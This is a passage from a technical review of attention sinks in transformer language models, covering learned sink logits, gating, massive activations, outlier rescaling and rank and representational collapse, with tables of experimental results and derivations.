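To act as a bias, a key must give a high logit for most queries while ordinary keys do not, which requires enough dimensions to separate them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues varied the number of dimensions per head in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model. With 32 heads, the sink rate fell from 46.0% at 128 dimensions to 4.1% at 8. Narrow heads also weaken the model overall, so they ran a second series that kept the total number of dimensions across heads fixed. The sink rate still fell, from 52.1% with 16 heads of 256 dimensions to 11.0% with 512 heads of 8. Perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7, a much smaller change.

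The direct evidence for a key bias over a value bias comes from models with 60 million parameters, whose losses differ by at most 0.02. A learned value might help a larger model even if it has no visible benefit at this size.

### The learned sink logit in gpt-oss

OpenAI built a form of key bias into gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models with public weights. As OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains, each head has a learned bias in the denominator of softmax, which lets it pay no attention to any token. With $z_{ij}$ again for the logit of key *j* for query *i*, and $b$ for the head's learned number, the weights are

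$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\exp(b)+\sum_{m\le i}\exp(z_{im})}$$

*Heads of Security* (2026), a study of defences against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, describes the same step as an extra entry in the softmax. The model computes a share for that entry, discards it, and leaves the other weights as they are. The entry is equivalent to a key bias with a zero value vector, except that the entry's logit is the same for every query.

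Evan Miller's softmax-plus-one is the special case $b=0$. A learned logit can rise as high as a long text requires. At $b=10.8$, it receives 98% of the weight when there are 1,000 content keys with a logit of 0. If one of those keys instead matches the query with a logit of 14, that key receives 96% of the weight, and the sink logit's share drops to 4%. The effect of the constant $b$ on the output therefore varies with the content keys' logits, and $b$ works as a threshold that a token's logit must exceed to influence the head much.

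*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b still has sinks on its first token, mainly in the middle layers, along with massive activations. This suggests that sinks do more than store spare attention, since gpt-oss should not need a sink on a real token for that purpose. The sink rate rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because the layers alternate between attending to the whole text and to a window of 128 tokens, which often excludes the first token.

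The paper proposes that gpt-oss still needs a value bias and keeps using the first token to add one, because the sink logit comes with no value vector. This would support Mingjie Sun and colleagues over Gu and colleagues. Another possible reason is that the logit of a real key depends on the query, so a head can place more weight on the first token for some queries than for others. The sink logit, a single number per head, does not allow this. Training gpt-oss with a learned key and a zero value would help decide between the two explanations.

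*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the input is one token repeated many times, Llama 2 loses its sink and gpt-oss keeps it. The paper attributes this to small differences that gpt-oss's learned sink logits create between identical tokens. In ordinary softmax, the weights on the tokens add up to 1, so averaging identical value vectors gives the same output at every position. With a sink logit, the total weight on real tokens grows with their number, which can create such differences. For a sink logit of $b=2$ and token logits of 0, the total is 0.12 at the first token and 0.90 at the 64th. The first token therefore gets a different output from the later ones, and the next layers can single it out.

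### Small value vectors that still matter

In large models the sink's value vector is short but not zero, and a short vector can still have an effect when nearly all the attention falls on it. Setting the output in the decomposition to zero gives

$$v_{\text{sink}}=-\frac{1-s}{s}\,\bar v$$

With a sink weight of 0.9, the sink's value vector cancels the content average exactly if it points the opposite way and is one ninth as long. If the sink weight drops to 0.5, the same vector leaves 44% of the content average in the output. Such a sink can suppress an idle head's output more fully than a zero value vector could, while subtracting little from the output when the head is active.

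*Contribution Weights* (2026) offers evidence for such cancellation. The study compared head outputs with the mean direction of the value vectors of all tokens other than the sink. Small outputs were roughly at right angles to this direction or pointed slightly away from it. When the researchers set the sink's value vector to zero, these outputs all lay close to the mean direction. In those heads, the sink had been cancelling the residue left by many small attention weights. The effect of the sink's value vector therefore depends on what it cancels, so the vector is neither empty nor simply a constant for later layers to use.

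*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) also reports that small sink values are not redundant, here in models that process other kinds of input besides text. The researchers rotated the head outputs of all other tokens towards the sink's value vector without changing their lengths, and performance consistently improved. They interpret the sink's contribution as a bias that all tokens share. The gains show that the direction of the sink's value vector has some meaning for later layers, but they don't show that sinks form in order to provide that direction.

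The ablations by Gu and colleagues are still evidence against the idea that sinks form because of their value vectors, since heads in their models used a key with a zero value just as readily. Once a model has a sink, it can learn to use the sink's value vector.

### Sinks that mark tokens

Some texts have a second or third sink further in, at positions that depend on the text, which a constant bias does not explain. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that these sinks carry information through a mechanism they call "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches the attention of the tokens after it, and its value vector adds the same tag to each of them. The tokens then carry the tag in the residual stream, where later layers can use it to tell which tokens belong together. Zhang and colleagues accept the bias account for the first token and apply theirs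 to later sinks.

They illustrate the mechanism with a two-layer attention model that must average the numbers after a separator. Each number *x* enters as the vector (*x*, −1), and the separator enters as (0, −*g*), where *g* is large.

1. In the first layer, the logit between two tokens is the product of their vectors. A number after the separator has a logit of *g* with the separator and of only $x_ix_k+1$ with another number $x_k$. For large *g*, nearly all its attention goes to the separator.
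2. The value matrix erases the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator's value is (0, *g*). Adding it turns each later number from (*x*, −1) into roughly (*x*, *g* − 1). This large second coordinate is the tag.
3. Numbers before the separator cannot see it. They attend to one another and receive (0, 1), which brings their second coordinate to 0. The separator attends to itself and also ends at 0.
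4. In the second layer, the last token's logits depend on the second coordinate. Its attention goes in equal shares to the tagged numbers, and the output is their average.

For the input 0.5, separator, 0.2, 0.4 with *g* = 20, the last two numbers get a tag of about 19, and the model outputs 0.3. The sink's value vector is constant here, and the information is in the sink weight, which is close to 1 for numbers after the separator and 0 for numbers before it.

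Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with these parameters solves the task as *g* grows without limit. They also claim that averaging makes the mechanism necessary, but their proof does not rule out other solutions.

Their evidence from language models comes mainly from Phi-3 Medium. One head in layer 3 has two sinks, and its outputs fall into two groups according to which sink a token attends to. A similar grouping appears in layer 17, so the difference persists, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, they compared three methods of removing half of the model's weights. One method, which preserves certain simple structures in the weight matrices, kept the sinks, while the other two lost some of them. All three compressed models scored about equally on the MMLU knowledge test without worked examples. With up to five examples in the prompt, the model that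 kept its sinks scored higher than the others. This fits the idea that tags help a model tell the examples apart, but compression damages much besides sinks, so the gap may have another cause.

Tags also require sinks with different value vectors. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations make the normalized vectors of sink tokens nearly identical, so two such sinks would give other tokens nearly the same tag. That tag could still distinguish tokens that can attend to a sink from those that can't, but it couldn't show which sink a token attended to.

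### Sinks without massive activations

Mingjie Sun and colleagues argued that models use massive activations to build their implicit biases. Two later studies tested this link, one by suppressing massive activations in trained models and the other by training models that do not develop them.

Owen and colleagues repeated the overwriting experiment on a wide range of models, with a BOS token before each text. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of these models.

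| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their averages is harmless in all of these models, which confirms that the activations are nearly constant. Setting them to zero ruins Llama and Mistral but hardly affects Phi-4 or OPT. Massive activations are therefore not indispensable biases in every model, although the 2024 study had suggested they were, based on two sizes of Llama 2. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to tell the two kinds of model apart, but they noticed that the damage tends to be worst in models where massive activations rise abruptly in the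 first layers and then stay level.

The bias account could still be correct despite the harmless cases. The experiment changes only the first layer with massive activations. In OPT these activations build up gradually over many layers, so later layers may replace what the experiment removed. The perplexities also do not measure whether the sinks survived.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues avoided both problems by training models from scratch and measuring their sinks. Their baseline is a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text. Like most current models, it rescales each token's vector before every attention or feed-forward block but adds the block's output to the residual stream as it is. They changed this step in three ways:

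| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Each coordinate squashed separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Rescaling a block's output prevents it from adding enormous values to the residual stream. Squashing each coordinate separately prevents one huge coordinate from shrinking all the others, so it can no longer be used to make a token's vector constant. The largest activation fell by 86% to 98%, while the sink rate stayed within four points of the baseline or rose, and perplexity did not get worse.

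Massive activations can also grow while sinks become less common. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink rate fell to 13.0% while the largest activation grew to 38,470. Something other than building sinks must therefore also affect the size of massive activations.

These results refute the claim that a sink needs massive activations, but sinks could still act as biases, because a BOS token in first position has the same key and value in every text, whatever the size of its activations. The same series of models provides stronger evidence against the idea that sinks supply a missing constant. Fixed multipliers on the heads' outputs left the sinks in place, while multipliers computed from the current token's representation largely removed them.

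## Sinks as substitutes for an output gate

According to the gate account, the sink substitutes for a missing output gate, a multiplier between 0 and 1 that the model would compute from the current token. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, putting attention weight *s* on the sink scales the rest of the head's output by 1 − *s*, and this factor can change from one token to the next. When *s* is close to 1, the head outputs almost nothing, which is the no-op case.

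### The gate inside softmax

Write $z_{\text{sink}}$ for the sink's logit, $z_j$ for the logits of the other tokens, and Λ for the logarithm of their summed exponentials. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^{\Lambda}$ gives the factor the form of a sigmoid, σ:

$$\Lambda=\ln\sum_{j\ne\text{sink}}e^{z_j},\qquad 1-s=\frac{e^{\Lambda}}{e^{\Lambda}+e^{z_{\text{sink}}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Lambda-z_{\text{sink}})}}=\sigma(\Lambda-z_{\text{sink}})$$

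*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* derives this form and notes that explicit gates usually use a sigmoid too. Λ is a soft maximum of the content tokens' logits. For *n* content tokens, it lies between the largest logit and that logit plus ln *n*. The gate therefore opens when a content token matches the query better than the sink does. In the earlier gpt-oss example, a single matching key raises the gate from 0.02 to 0.96.

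A drawback of the implicit gate is that the logits controlling it also determine how the head divides its attention among the content tokens. The two functions are separable in principle, because adding the same amount to every content logit opens the gate without changing that division. But the head has to use the same queries and keys for both, whereas an explicit gate has its own parameters.

The derivation assumes that the sink's value vector is zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* tests this by setting the first token's value vector to zero in trained models. Doing so only in heads that give the first token more than 75% of their attention did not lower the average score on nine tests in either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. Doing so in every head lowered the 8B model's average from 70.36 to 64.10 and its score on the MMLU knowledge test from 75.42 to 50.27, while the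 14B model's average fell by one point. The paper calls this loss negligible, which is fair only for the 14B model. The zero-value assumption therefore works for the heads with the strongest sinks, but in other heads the first token contributes something the model uses.

### Adding an explicit gate

If sinks are makeshift gates, a model with a real gate should not form them, even if it keeps softmax. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such models at a realistic scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Their main model is a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. It sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks, so it uses 2.54 billion parameters per token. They also trained ordinary (dense) models with 1.7 billion parameters. Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues had already found in 2023 that gates reduce extreme attention in BERT and in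 image models.

The gated output of a head for token *i* is

$$o_i'=o_i\odot\sigma(Wx_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the token's normalized vector as it enters the attention layer, *W* is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Qiu and colleagues tried gates in five places: on the queries, on the keys, on the values, on each head's output, and after the matrix that combines the heads. A gate on the head's output worked best, lowering perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. A gate on the values lowered it to 5.820, and the other three hardly helped.

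The next table compares versions of the 15-billion-parameter model, each trained on 400 billion tokens. First-token attention is the average share of attention that goes to the first token, not a sink rate.

| Gate | Average gate value | First-token attention | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Head output, one value per coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Head output, one value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
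| Head output, same values for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Head output, fixed after training | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Head output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

All these models keep ordinary softmax, so each head's attention weights still sum to 1. The sink nearly disappears when the head has a suitable gate, and the dense models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens also lost their sinks. The sum-to-one constraint is therefore not enough to produce a sink.

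The weaker gates help to show what the sink was doing. A gate with a single value per head, which is exactly what 1 − *s* provides, removes most of the sink while adding only 1.6 million parameters. If all heads share the same gate values, much of the sink remains, presumably because different heads have to be idle at different tokens. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that receives attention, so it cannot turn a head off for one query and on for the next. The last gate in the table can halve an output but never bring it close to zero, and the sink stays almost at full strength.

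That last gate, limited to between 0.5 and 1, also helps test whether models predict better because they have lost the sink. Any gate on the head's output makes the layer more expressive by adding a nonlinear step between two matrices that would otherwise act as one. The limited gate achieves nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity with the sink still in place, so the best gate's improvement does not measure how much harm sinks do.

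Qiu and colleagues also measured the average magnitude of the head outputs. In the model with the best gate, it was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it. The value after the gate was close to that of the ungated model, as one would expect if the gate shrinks the outputs in place of the sink.

### Scores on longer texts

For the long-context tests, Qiu and colleagues trained a gated and an ungated model further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then extended the models' context length to 128,000 tokens without more training, using YaRN, a method that rescales the position codes. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. The first two columns of scores are from before the YaRN extension.

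| Text length | Ungated | Gated | Ungated, with YaRN | Gated, with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 16,000 | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

At lengths the models had trained on, the gate made little difference, so the sink did not noticeably impair the use of long texts. A large gap appeared only with YaRN, even at lengths both models had handled well before. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model relies on the sink to regulate its attention, and that this regulation fails when the position codes change without retraining. Consistent with this, the position codes directly affect the logits whose difference forms the implicit gate, but they do not directly affect an explicit gate. However, the gated model differs in other ways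 too, and they offer no rigorous explanation of the gap.

### Gates that depend on the current token

Shangwen Sun and colleagues repeated the gating experiment in their Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters and varied what the gate depends on. A per-channel gate has a separate value for each coordinate of the head's output.

| Gate depends on | Number of gate values | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
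|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Current hidden state | Per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Current hidden state | Per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Current hidden state | One for all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Nothing (fixed) | Per channel | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Nothing (fixed) | Per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Nothing (fixed) | One for all heads | 44.3% | 1,797 | 10.2 |
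| Position | – | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Token embedding | – | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

The results agree with those of Qiu and colleagues, although the two groups measured sinks differently. Only a gate that depends on the current hidden state and differs between heads removes most of the sinks. *Gated Sparse Attention* (Shen and Shen, 2026) also reports that first-token attention falls from 47% to about 5% with gating. However, its figures for the standard and gated models match those of Qiu and colleagues after rounding, so it cannot serve as an independent replication.

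A token embedding is the vector a model looks up for a token before it processes any context. Shangwen Sun and colleagues count a gate based on this embedding among the failures, but it removes about a third of the sinks. Some heads may need information about only the current token. One example is the head that Guo and colleagues trained on character strings, where the current character determines whether there is anything to copy. Gemma's apostrophe head needs more information because it responds to the previous token.

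### What remains of the bias account

These experiments are evidence against reading the sink as a constant bias. If *s* were the same for every token, the sink would only scale a head's other contributions by a fixed factor and add a fixed vector. Sinks remain when a fixed gate provides the same scaling. A gate that depends on the hidden state removes them without raising perplexity, even though it adds no fixed vector. Sinks therefore do not seem to make up for the lack of a fixed scaling factor or a fixed vector.

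This appears to conflict with the earlier finding that a learned key or sink logit, which is also a constant, takes over from the first token. The conflict disappears once one separates a constant parameter from a constant effect. For a learned sink logit *b*, the derivation above gives

$$1-s=\sigma(\Lambda-b)$$

Although *b* is fixed, Λ depends on how well the current query matches the text, so the resulting gate changes from token to token. A learned key with a zero value vector makes the gate more flexible because its logit also depends on the query. By contrast, the learned value that Gu and colleagues added after softmax has a constant effect, and the sink stayed on the first token when they added it. The key-bias version of the account therefore still describes how to build a gate, but there is less support for the value-bias version as an explanation of why sinks form.

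If the gate account is right, a learned sink logit and an explicit gate should also be about equally useful. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* compares them in models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters. In the largest, the average benchmark score was 46.35 with a learned logit, 46.30 with an explicit gate and 45.46 with neither. The two additions also scored nearly the same at 0.6 billion parameters, but at 1 billion the learned logit scored 0.6 points higher.

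The same models differed in how quickly their heads specialized. The researchers averaged each head's gate over many tokens and tracked how unequal these averages were within a layer. The inequality rose sharply at the start of training in models with explicit gates and more gradually in ordinary models. Ordinary models may be slower because they first have to shrink the first token's value vector and direct attention to it. The researchers offer this sequence as a hypothesis, since the steps can overlap.

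When Shangwen Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096, the sink rate fell to 1.2%. This result fits the gate account less well, because heads should still need to be idle at those positions. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads predict from nearby words, by reducing the influence of distant ones. Another possibility is that idle heads have less to suppress in a long text, because an average over thousands of unrelated value vectors is already small.

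### Outliers as a way to rescale

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend the gate account beyond attention. They propose "outlier-driven rescaling", in which a normalized layer uses one extreme value to rescale all the others. In attention, a large sink logit reduces the weights on all other tokens. In the residual stream, the corresponding outlier is a "residual sink", a coordinate that is unusually large for almost every token, whereas massive activations occur on only a few tokens.

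The normalization in question is RMSNorm, which divides a vector *x* of *d* coordinates by their root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight:

$$y_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{m=1}^{d}x_m^2}}$$

In a vector with 99 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 30, the root mean square is about 3.2. Dividing by it reduces the ordinary coordinates to 0.32 and the outlier to 9.5. If the outlier's weight λ is 0.004, its output is only 0.04. The outlier therefore rescales the other coordinates but adds little to the output, much like a sink token with a small value vector. Qiu and colleagues found such a case in one of their models, where coordinate 304 was large for nearly all tokens and its weight fell as low as 0.004, while most weights were close to 1.

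Tests of this idea used models with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. Some versions replace RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each coordinate separately, so an outlier in one cannot affect the rest. Other versions cap the size of activations in the residual stream.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Baseline, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
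| Baseline, clipped at 100 or at 10 | – | Training failed |
| Attention gate | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Attention gate, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Dynamic Tanh, attention gate | 32 | 2.041 |
| Dynamic Tanh, attention gate, gate after each Dynamic Tanh | 53 | 1.969 |
| Attention gate, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Attention gate, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

The clearest evidence is that clipping outliers at 100 makes training fail without an attention gate, while a model with a gate can be trained with a limit of 10 and performs only slightly worse. Outliers thus seem to matter most when the model has no explicit way to rescale its attention output.

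The last two rows test two replacements for residual sinks. PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before RMSNorm, so the outlier can arise from a parameter instead of the residual stream. It is the counterpart of a learned sink logit. GatedNorm is the counterpart of an output gate. It computes a gate from the normalized vector *y* with a small two-layer network and applies it to the same vector:

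$$y'=y\odot\sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big)$$

Swish is a smooth nonlinear function, and the network's inner layer can be as narrow as 16 coordinates. In a 24-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that already had attention gates, GatedNorm raised the average benchmark score from 52.71 to 54.79. When Qiu and colleagues stored the model's weights and activations in 4 bits, the score fell by 1.4 points with GatedNorm and 1.8 without it.

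Differences of a few thousandths in the table could easily change in repeated runs, but the failures and the poor result for Dynamic Tanh are substantial. Even so, the paper's title goes too far in calling this rescaling "essential". A model with linear attention, which combines tokens without softmax, reached a loss of 1.933, lower than that of any model in the table. This model had no attention outliers to rescale with, although it still had RMSNorm and residual sinks.

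Shangwen Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that Dynamic Tanh performed as well as RMSNorm. The learning rate may explain the disagreement. Sun and colleagues used a rate of 0.0003. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, but their plain Dynamic Tanh model converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Outliers may therefore be needed more for fast training than for a good final model. Qiu and colleagues leave open why models need rescaling at all.

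### Newer designs and very long texts

The implicit gate becomes harder to keep closed as a text grows, because the sink needs a higher logit. If a sink logit holds the gate at 0.02 with 4,000 equally irrelevant content keys, the same logit gives a gate value of 0.83 with a million. A learned sink logit has the same weakness because it is fixed after training, whereas an explicit gate does not directly depend on the number of keys.

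Several recent models use one of the two remedies. Qwen3-Next has explicit gates in its attention layers. Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that it had weaker sinks than the other models they compared and that its largest activation was only 38.5, though one coordinate remained a residual sink. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink logit, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that its first token can still receive substantial attention.

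Reports disagree about gpt-oss, which has the same kind of logit. Qiu and colleagues say its real tokens no longer act as sinks or have massive activations, while *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* found both in the 20-billion-parameter version. Qiu and colleagues averaged attention maps over all layers, which can hide sinks that occur in only some layers.

Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and gated attention over the whole text in the other 24, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026). It also has attention residuals, which strengthened sinks in Luo and colleagues' experiments, so the residuals may offset any reduction in sinks from the other two mechanisms. The model accepts a million tokens, but its technical report gives benchmark scores and no sink measurements.

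Rizwan and colleagues did not measure Kimi K3 either. They trained models with about one million parameters on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on up to 768. Adding a gate lowered first-token attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, but three runs of the ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the difference is weak evidence that the gate had an effect. The average gate value was 0.686, against 0.116 in the large model of Qiu and colleagues (2025). The gates had not learned to close after such brief training, so they could not replace the sink.

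In a more informative control experiment from the same study, Rizwan and colleagues trained the ungated model to predict only the final answer instead of every next token. First-token attention fell to 4.9%, with similar results in all three runs, and the model answered about as well as before. This fits the gate account, since training does not push a head to suppress its output at positions where that output does not affect the loss.

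## Sinks as a limit on mixing between tokens: the argument

The explanations so far consider one head at a time. Barbero and colleagues (2025) instead argue that sinks limit over-mixing, which happens when many heads average over tokens across many layers. Their argument draws on three earlier ideas about how transformers lose information: rank collapse, representational collapse and over-squashing.

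### Repeated averaging

A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. Suppose that each token is a single number and that each layer replaces it with the plain average of all the tokens it can attend to. Without a causal mask, the tokens 0, 6 and 12 all become 6 after one layer. With a causal mask, they become 0, 3 and 6 after one layer and 0, 1.5 and 3 after two. After ten layers, all three lie within 0.012 of zero.

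With causal masking, tokens approach the first token instead of the overall average, because the first token attends only to itself and never changes. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for causal softmax attention without residual connections. As layers are added, the share of each token's content that comes from the first token approaches 1.

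The same effect occurs in graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points. Researchers in that field call it over-smoothing. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, Lee (2025) compares it to stirring dollops of paint, which first form swirls and eventually become a single colour.

### Rank collapse and depth

Rank collapse is the convergence of all token representations towards their common mean as layers are stacked. The name comes from the matrix *X* that has one row per token: once all its rows are identical, its rank is at most 1. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, measure how far *n* tokens are from this state by their spread around the mean $\bar x$:

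$$\mu(X)=\Big\|X-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}X\Big\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-\bar x\|^2}$$

A model with *L* layers has collapsed to within a tolerance Δ if $\mu(X^{(L)})<\Delta$.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that pure attention can collapse extremely fast. They subtract from *X* the common row that leaves the smallest remainder, and call this remainder the residual, res(*X*). For a network with one head per layer and no causal mask, they show that

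$$\|\mathrm{res}(X^{(L)})\|\;\le\;c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\|\mathrm{res}(X^{(0)})\|^{3^L}$$

where *c* depends on the size of the weight matrices. Each layer thus turns a residual of size *r* into one no larger than $c\,r^3$. With *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 10⁻⁸ after three. The collapse speeds up because similar tokens produce similar queries, distribute their attention in nearly the same way, and so receive nearly the same average. The bound guarantees collapse only if the initial residual is small enough, but Dong and colleagues observed it more widely.

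Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that the collapse is slower but still exponential with a causal mask. After $L$ layers, the spread is at most a constant times $(1-\varepsilon)^L$, where $\varepsilon$ is a lower limit on the attention weight that any token gives to any token it can see.

These theorems leave out parts of a real transformer that work against collapse. The most important is the residual connection, which adds a layer's output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. When Dong and colleagues removed these connections from trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models, the token vectors quickly became alike. They also proved that, with residual connections, infinitely many parameter settings keep the spread from shrinking at any depth. Feed-forward layers can slow the collapse too. Dong and colleagues thought normalization made no difference, but Wu and colleagues (2024)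 constructed cases in which it prevents full collapse.

The proposed remedy also depends on residual connections. In the example with 0, 6 and 12, suppose the two later tokens each put 0.8 of their attention on the first token and split the rest evenly among the remaining tokens they can see, including themselves. After one layer they become 1.2 and 1.8, which are closer together than the 3 and 6 that uniform attention gives. Without residual connections, a sink therefore speeds up the collapse. A sink preserves differences between tokens only if each token keeps its own vector and the sink adds little to it. The theorems that establish the danger of collapse describe models without residual connections, in which a sink would not help.

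Súkeník and colleagues narrow this gap by analysing a single attention step with normalization and a residual connection. They vary attention from purely diagonal, where each token attends only to itself, to uniform. Denser attention makes tokens more alike if the head's combined value and output matrix tends to preserve the differences between them. If the matrix instead reverses those differences, but not too strongly, denser attention makes tokens less alike, because diagonal attention would have cancelled part of each token's distinct content.

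In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B, roughly half of the heads met the condition for greater similarity, and few met the condition for lower similarity. Replacing the learned attention with uniform attention also made tokens clearly more similar. Over-mixing is therefore a risk in trained models with residual connections, at least within a single step. These measurements do not show how far the effect would accumulate across layers, or whether a model trained without sinks would learn other matrices to counteract it.

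### Representational collapse and context length

A second kind of collapse depends on the length of the text. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, compare a text with a copy in which the last token appears once more. They prove that the final representations of the last token in the two texts become arbitrarily close as the texts grow, provided that information about position fades with distance. In a causal model, a token's representation does not depend on what follows it, so the condition can also refer to the last two tokens of the longer text:

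$$\|x_n^{(L)}-x_{n-1}^{(L)}\|<\Delta$$

Suppose attention is uniform, and one token averages *n* tokens while another averages the same tokens except the last. The difference between the two averages shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. This convergence is called representational collapse.

In Gemma 7B, the difference shrank almost to the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repetitions of the digit 1. Random digits delayed the collapse, and a comma after every third digit kept the representations apart. Barbero and colleagues (2024) found a related failure in Google's Gemini 1.5 when they asked it for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits.

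Rank collapse implies representational collapse. If the spread μ is below Δ/2, every token lies within Δ/2 of the mean, so the last two tokens lie within Δ of each other. The reverse does not hold. In the sequence 0, 10, 5, 5, the last two tokens are identical, but the spread is √50, or about 7.1.

Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue that inactive heads slow both rank collapse and representational collapse, but this is doubtful for representational collapse. If a model adds no position codes to its token vectors, the two repeated tokens start out identical and only attention can separate them, so a head that does nothing leaves them identical. A sink might still help, because its share of attention falls as the number of other tokens grows, which gives the model some information about length. But that would be a use of attention, not a limit on mixing. The argument that sinks slow collapse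 by limiting mixing is therefore stronger for rank collapse.

### The sensitivity bound

The third idea, over-squashing, is the loss of information when a model compresses too much input into a vector of fixed size. Barbero and colleagues (2024) measure it by

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\|$$

where $y_n$ is the last token's final representation after normalization. This derivative gives the effect of a small change to input token *i*. If it is close to zero, the model's prediction hardly depends on that token.

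The causal mask makes this loss uneven, because information from earlier tokens has more paths to the last token's final representation. In each layer, information can stay at its current token or move to a later one. In a model with 32 layers, information from the last token has one path, information from the token just before it has 32, and information from the token four places before the last has 52,360.

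In 2025, Barbero and colleagues extended their earlier bound to models with several heads. For the effect of input token *i* on token *j* after *L* layers, they obtain

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\|\;\le\;C_{\max}^{L}\sum_{k\in\mathcal P_{i\to j}}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\,\bar\alpha^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

The terms on the right are as follows:

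- $C_{\max}$ limits how much any layer's learned matrices and feed-forward network can magnify a small change. It appears once for each layer.
- *k* is a path from *i* to *j*. It names the token that holds the information after each layer, and the causal mask prevents it from moving backwards.
- $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{j,i}$ is the total attention that token *j* gives to token *i* across all heads in layer ℓ. If *i* and *j* are the same token, it also includes a residual term for the information that bypasses attention.

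The theorem as stated sets the residual term to 1/*H* for *H* heads, but its proof gives 1. The two agree for a single head.

Suppose a model with two layers and one head per layer processes two content tokens, *a* followed by *b*. Without a sink, *a* attends only to itself, and *b* attends equally to *a* and itself. With a sink in front, both tokens place a weight of 0.8 on the sink. *a* places the remaining 0.2 on itself, and *b* splits it equally between *a* and itself. The weights are the same in both layers.

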